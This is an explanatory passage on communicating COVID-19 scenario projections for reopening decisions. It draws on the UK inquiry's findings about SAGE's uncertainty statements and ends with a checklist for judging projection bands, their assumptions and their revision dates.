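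Politicians and advisers both contributed to the problem. Governments asked for modelling of options too specific for the evidence to support an answer, and advisers were under pressure to give a single best prediction. SAGE stated its confidence only occasionally, which England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, later regretted. Hallett recommends that future minutes give confidence levels and explain the main uncertainties, and that decision-makers receive short training in modelling at the start of an emergency. In its reply, the UK government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy.

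Training may not be enough, since even people who know the distinction can overlook it. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, critics accused the inquiry of presenting a modelled scenario as a firm conclusion when it said that an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives. The criticism has some merit, because the earlier lockdown never happened and so nobody can compare the scenario with real events. Researchers can only test the model against what did happen and show how the estimate changes with the model's assumptions.

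### Reporting conditions and revision dates

The conditions should appear beside every curve. For the example city, a caption could read:

> This scenario shows infections if contact rises by 20% when shops open on 1 June and then stays at that level. It assumes an R of 0.9 before opening, closed schools and no new variant. It is not a forecast. The next revision is due on 16 June.

The curve should also stop where the assumptions stop being useful. SPI-M-O explained that infections that have already occurred largely determine what happens over the next three weeks, and that its models were very uncertain beyond six weeks. Drawing the curve as one solid line for nine months hides this difference. Advisers who need a longer projection can show it separately, as a comparison between policies.

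Which of three scenarios falls in the middle depends only on which scenarios the analysts chose, yet readers tend to take the middle one as the most likely. In the example city, the scenarios are rises in contact of 10%, 20% and 40%. If the analysts replaced the 10% scenario with a 60% one, the 40% scenario would be in the middle, without any new evidence. The hub's usual set of four scenarios avoids this problem because it has no middle one. Advisers who think one scenario is more likely than the others should say so and give a probability or a level of confidence.

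Advisers should set the revision date by when the data will be available. With the CDC's delays for COVID-19, the first seven-day estimate of R that lies wholly after a reopening on 1 June is available around 16 June. An earlier revision would mostly repeat the R from before the reopening. Advisers should also name events that would make them revise sooner, such as a new variant or a change in the rules. Howerton and colleagues discarded projections once a variant caused half of all infections, but that would be too late for revising the bands.

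England's 2021 reopening plan allowed for such revisions. Before each step, the government considered new projections and checked four conditions, one of which was that no new variant had changed the risk. After Delta arrived, the government delayed the last step from 21 June to 19 July. The boundaries may need revising as well as the projections. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) tested 78 reopening strategies under many different assumptions and found that fixed case thresholds might work less well than thresholds that change over time.

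### A checklist for judging a set of bands

- Do the analysts give the last observed R with its interval, its date and the generation interval behind it?
- Do they state what they assume about contact, immunity, variants and restrictions beside each curve?
- Do the boundaries refer to a named harm and a deadline, and do they change with the current number of infections?
- Does each label describe the projected outcome, or only the size of the assumed reopening?
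- Have several models produced the projections, and do they agree on the size of the risk as well as the order of the plans?
- If the analysts present one scenario as the likeliest, do they give a probability and a reason?
- Have they set a revision date and named the events that would bring it forward?
- Have they recorded which data will show what actually happened, so that they can later score the closest scenario and rerun the model?
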